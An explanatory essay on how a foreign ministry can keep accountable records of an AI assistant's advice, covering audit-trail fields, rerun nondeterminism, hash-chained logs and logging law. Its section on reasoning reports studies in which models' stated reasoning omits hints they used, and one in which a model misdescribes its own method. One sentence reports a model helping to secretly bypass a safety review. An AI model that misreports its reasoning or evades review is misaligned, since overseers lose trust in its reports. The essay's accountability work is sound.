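Records about diplomacy often stay closed for much longer than the careers of the people involved.

| Record | When outsiders can normally expect access |
|---|---|
| A US president's records | Requests begin five years after the president leaves office; some categories, including secrets and confidential advice, can stay closed for up to 12 years |
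| A US agency's internal deliberations | The exemption for deliberation ends after 25 years, though other exemptions may still apply |
| Major US foreign policy documents | The State Department has a legal duty to publish them within 30 years, which it often misses |
| British records selected for the archives | Transfer after 20 years, unless the government obtains permission to keep them longer |

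If Trump leaves office in January 2029, the public could first request a surviving Grok transcript in January 2034, and restrictions on certain categories of records would normally last until January 2041. One of these restrictions covers confidential advice between a president and advisers, so historians' access could depend on whether Grok counts as an adviser. A classified transcript would remain closed for other reasons.

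Some of this delay is justified, since an early release could expose a source or ruin a negotiation. Congressional committees can see some material decades before the public does. But somebody has to keep a chat for all those years, and the software's default settings may determine within a day whether it is kept, as they did in the first version of StateChat.

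## What must a record contain for responsibility to be traced?

A saved chat would show an inquiry what the desk officer typed and what the assistant answered, but not which sentences reached the minister, whether anyone had compared them with the cables, or whether they affected the decision. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot has recommended an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version, settings and approvals were in force that day. In many organisations, these facts are scattered across engineers' tools, configuration files and emails.

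A ministry can decide what to record by considering what an inquiry would ask. An inquiry would ask what the official wanted to know, what the model received and produced, and what people changed afterwards. It would also ask who checked the claims and against what, who approved the draft, whether anyone objected, and whether any of this affected the decision.

Software can record a model's inputs and outputs, but not whether an officer read a cable carefully or what a colleague's "ok" covered. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs miss these human steps, and proposes recording when authority passes between people and the system, when someone checks the system's work, and who is responsible for the final decision.

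### The attaché record

The table shows such a record, filled in for the version of the attaché case where the neighbour closes a consulate. For each field, the last column gives a question nobody could answer with confidence if only that field were missing.

| Field | Entry | Question left open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The supplier's March release | Did the ministry ever test the model that wrote this page? |
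| System prompt | Version 14, unchanged for two months | Did a new instruction cause the omission? |
| Settings | Temperature 1; the search returns five passages, not whole cables | Could the assistant have seen a complete cable? |
| Prompt and uploads | "Should we expel the attaché, and how would they respond?", with the security service's assessment | Did the officer ask an open question or push for expulsion? |
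| Retrieved documents | Five passages, including page 1 but not page 2 of the ambassador's cable | Did the model ignore the consulate or never receive that page? |
| Output | The full page with three options; one attempt | Did the forecast come from the assistant or the officer? |
| Edits | The officer rewrote the opening and cut the sanctions option | Who removed sanctions from the minister's choices? |
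| Sources checked | Officer read the security assessment but did not open the cable | Did anyone compare the forecast with its source? |
| Clearances | Two names and times; legal department: lawfulness only; cyber office: attribution only | Did any office approve the forecast? |
| Dissent | None | Did a colleague object? |
| Decision | Minister approved expulsion at 19:20: "Agreed, as they will only answer in kind" | Did the forecast influence the minister? |

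With the whole record, an inquiry could quickly settle most of the argument. The assistant's owner would have to explain why the search cuts cables in half, and the officer would have to explain why such an important forecast went up unchecked. The supplier would have little to answer for. But if the list of retrieved passages were missing, the inquiry could not rule out that the model had received both pages and left out the second, so the supplier would come under suspicion too.

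An investigator could partly reconstruct the edits by comparing the AI output with the finished memorandum. This would show that the sanctions option had been removed, but not whether the officer or a clearing office removed it. When nobody objects, the dissent field still needs the entry "None" as evidence that someone asked, because a blank may only mean that nobody filled in the form.

Ministers will probably resist the last field, the written reason for their decision, more than any other. Without it, a minister who had already decided on expulsion could later blame the forecast, and one who had relied on the forecast could deny doing so. The reason might be incomplete or self-serving, but a parliamentary committee can question the minister about it.

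One shared file can hold the facts that apply to every memorandum, such as who approved the assistant for predicting foreign reactions and what tests it had passed. Ojewale and colleagues want approvals and waivers in the same log as technical changes, each with a named owner, a reason and any limits. An investigator could then use the version numbers in the attaché record to find the approvals in force that day.

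### Why running the model again is no substitute

If the ministry had kept the prompt but not the answer, an inquiry might try to recover the answer by running the prompt again. At temperature 1, it would get one of many possible answers. Answers usually still vary at temperature zero, although in theory they should not.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a Qwen model gave 80 different answers when sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and further differences followed.

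The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order of the additions. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. The desk officer's answer could therefore depend on how busy the supplier's servers were that afternoon. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the processors also affect the output, especially for models that reason at length.

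A language model's advice in a crisis can vary in substance when the same question is repeated. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise a president during a fictional confrontation between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. They collected 20 answers per simulation at temperature 1. All five models' answers varied by more than a change of wording could explain, and some pairs of recommendations had almost nothing in common. At temperature zero, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could shift most of the models' advice more than random sampling had. These models are old, but the 2026 nuclear benchmark also found that repeated answers often disagreed.

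A ministry that runs a model on its own machines can remove the variation caused by rounding. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests processed together no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The change slowed the model, and a separate test took 42 seconds instead of 26. Customers of a hosted model cannot make this change, and some leading models no longer accept a temperature setting, according to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026). The paper proposes recording the output when the model produces it.

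The model may no longer be available by the time an inquiry begins. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to its retired models fail. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would drop six models from its coding assistant in September, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which StateChat had used until March.

The archive also changes, because embassies would send cables about the neighbour's response after the expulsion. If investigators then asked the assistant how the neighbour would respond, its search could find those cables, and it would confidently "predict" the closure of the consulate. The investigators might wrongly conclude that the assistant had given the officer a clear warning and that the officer had ignored it.

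Agreement among several reruns is weak evidence that they reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a test environment at 24 points and restored five copies of each. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 points in one condition and 20 in another, because the saved version omitted the current position in a sequence of random numbers. The test did not involve a language model, so these rates don't apply to chatbots, but an inquiry could make the same mistake if nobody had thought to save one of the settings.

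Reruns are better suited to showing what would have changed an answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) edited one feature of a prompt at a time and collected 30 answers to each version. Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". In another case, a model helped to secretly bypass a safety review, and they attributed this to a line in the system prompt telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold".

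An inquiry could run the attaché prompt 30 times with page 1 of the cable and 30 times with both pages. If the consulate appeared in 28 of the answers with both pages, the faulty search would probably explain why the memorandum omitted it. If it appeared in only 10, the model would often omit it even when given both pages, and the supplier would again have to explain the omission. The inquiry would need the saved prompt, system prompt and documents, and access to the same model. Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped an AI agent predict the results of such tests.

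### Can the model explain its own answer?

Many models write out their reasoning step by step, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that this text often leaves out what determined the answer. It may therefore not give an inquiry the explanation it needs, even though it looks like one.

In one 2025 experiment, researchers added a suggested answer to multiple-choice questions. When the suggestion changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the suggestion about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39 percent. Other researchers examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly relied on something like a memorised table of approximate sums, but when asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of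 adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a similar test of 12 newer models with openly available parameters, in 41,832 runs. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 percent of cases for one model and 89.9 percent for another, with the rest in between. For hints that invited the model to agree with somebody's opinion, the average was 53.9 percent. A desk officer who types "I think we should expel him" gives a hint of this kind, and the assistant's reasons for expulsion may not mention it.

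Young also searched for words that referred to the hints. These words appeared in roughly 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the visible answers. A ministry should therefore save the reasoning text where it can, although many assistants hide it from users and some suppliers release only a summary.

Stated reasoning can still be useful. Barez and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that hint tests can overstate the problem, and a planted hint in a multiple-choice question is very different from a page of analysis about a neighbouring country. They also recommend continuing to use the reasoning for monitoring. In the attaché case, it might mention the ambassador's cable, which would give an investigator a reason to open the cable. But the record should include the reasoning as part of the output, to be checked like any other claim, and never list it as the cause of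 the recommendation.

### A log that shows later changes

The people who keep a record may be embarrassed by what it shows. After a consulate closes, for example, an officer could change the record from "did not open the cable" to "opened the cable". A hash chain makes such a change detectable.

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text. Any change to the text, even to one comma, gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same code under a modern method such as SHA-256. In a chain, the program calculates each hash from the new entry *e*ᵢ together with the hash of the entry before it:

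*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).

Real hashes of this type usually run to 64 characters. With invented four-character ones, part of the attaché log might look like this:

| Entry | Hash of the previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant forecasts one expulsion in reply | 07ad | 4b1f |
| Officer did not open the cable | 4b1f | 9a07 |
| Legal department clears the memorandum | 9a07 | c3d2 |

If somebody later alters the officer's entry, its hash changes from 9a07 to, say, 51ee. The legal department's entry still contains 9a07, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the break. But a person with full control of the log could use a program to recalculate every later hash in moments. The office must therefore give the latest hash to someone outside it, such as the national archives or parliament's auditor, perhaps every evening. An altered chain would end in a different hash from the one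 the recipient holds. The recipient learns nothing about the attaché, because the hash does not reveal the text.

Ojewale and colleagues built a working version and suggest using outside timestamping services for the same purpose. Even then, a change made before the evening's deposit would leave no trace. The chain also protects whatever the officer wrote at the time, even if it was false, and it can't reveal an exchange that nobody logged, such as one on a private phone.

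Some systems go further and keep only the hashes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a safety analysis tool that does this by default to limit the data it stores. If someone later produced a copy of the prompt, the hash would show whether the copy was genuine, but no one could recover a lost prompt from the hash, so a ministry would need to keep the text as well. It could store the texts separately and put only their hashes in the chain. It could then lawfully delete a text at the end of its retention period without breaking the chain.

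### Logging and labelling standards

The best-known legal duty to keep AI logs is Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It will apply to most of the listed high-risk uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment now in force postponed the date for the listed uses from August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), the delay is meant to give time for the necessary standards. Suppliers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, but many inquiries take longer than that to begin.

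Advice to a foreign minister is not on the high-risk list, so Article 12 matters here mainly as a model. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A ministry could easily adapt all four fields to a forecast.

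*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was in its final draft in June 2026 and that its European companion was also unfinished. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, lists European publication for June 2027. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier draft, which covers routine operation, automated monitoring and interventions by people. Much of the information logged under that draft would concern technical errors, including error codes, failed operations and attempts at recovery. Such records would help if the search crashed, but not with the attaché memorandum, because a system can omit a consulate from a fluent forecast without producing an error code.

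Rules on labelling are more advanced but less useful for tracing responsibility. Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, suppliers of systems that generate text must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems on the market before August. An officer's rewriting may remove the mark, and the mark shows only that a machine produced the words. A minister would learn more from a note beside the forecast, such as "Assistant's prediction, based on page 1 of the ambassador's cable; not checked." Neither Article 50(2) nor the logging standards require authors to label individual claims in this way, so a ministry would have to adopt the practice itself.

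### How much should a ministry log?

The objections to keeping every exchange under records law also apply to a ministry's own log. For example, staff may ask fewer candid questions, and the log would be valuable to spies. The size of the effect on candour is unknown, and Ojewale and colleagues leave field experiments on whether audit trails change behaviour to future work. They also warn against using logs as an excuse to monitor staff.

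Volume is another problem. A ministry where 5,000 people each send five prompts a day would log 6.25 million exchanges in a year of 250 working days. Another model would help to find documents in the log, but it should not decide who caused an error. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested models as auditors of other models' work. When none of the audited models had identified the true origin of an error, adding an earlier conclusion to an otherwise unchanged report made the auditor far worse at finding that origin.

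| Option | What it would preserve in the attaché case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full logging | Every prompt, passage and answer, including deleted attempts | Discourages candid questions and creates a large target for spies |
| Logging above a threshold of consequence | The exchanges behind the recommendation to expel | Someone has to recognise their importance in time |
| A short signed statement | The officer's own account of how the assistant contributed | Nobody can verify it without other evidence |

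The ministry could keep far fewer records by keeping only exchanges that contributed to certain types of advice, such as advice on expulsions, sanctions and the use of force. If it produced 400 such memoranda a year, each based on 15 exchanges, it would keep 6,000 exchanges instead of millions. But the importance of an exchange often becomes clear only later. The report on the Chinese ship began with a query about cargo, and the desk officer's search for precedents might have looked routine until the minister asked for advice.

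As a sensible compromise, the ministry could log everything in its assistant under seal for a limited period, perhaps six months. When an officer submits a memorandum above the threshold, the system would move the exchanges behind it to a permanent file, along with the clearances and the decision. It would delete the rest at the end of the period unless an incident or inquiry required it. Opening the sealed log should require approval from outside the officer's chain of command, and the system should record each opening. Spies could still steal the sealed log, but it would contain months of questions rather than decades.

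The signed statement would still be useful, because the minister can read it before deciding. In the attaché case, two sentences would be enough: "The assistant drafted the options and predicted the neighbour's response. I read the security assessment but not the cable behind the prediction." Signing this takes less than a minute, and an officer who sees the second sentence may read the cable before signing. The form should also cover tools outside the ministry, since a chatbot on a private phone leaves no entry in the ministry's log.
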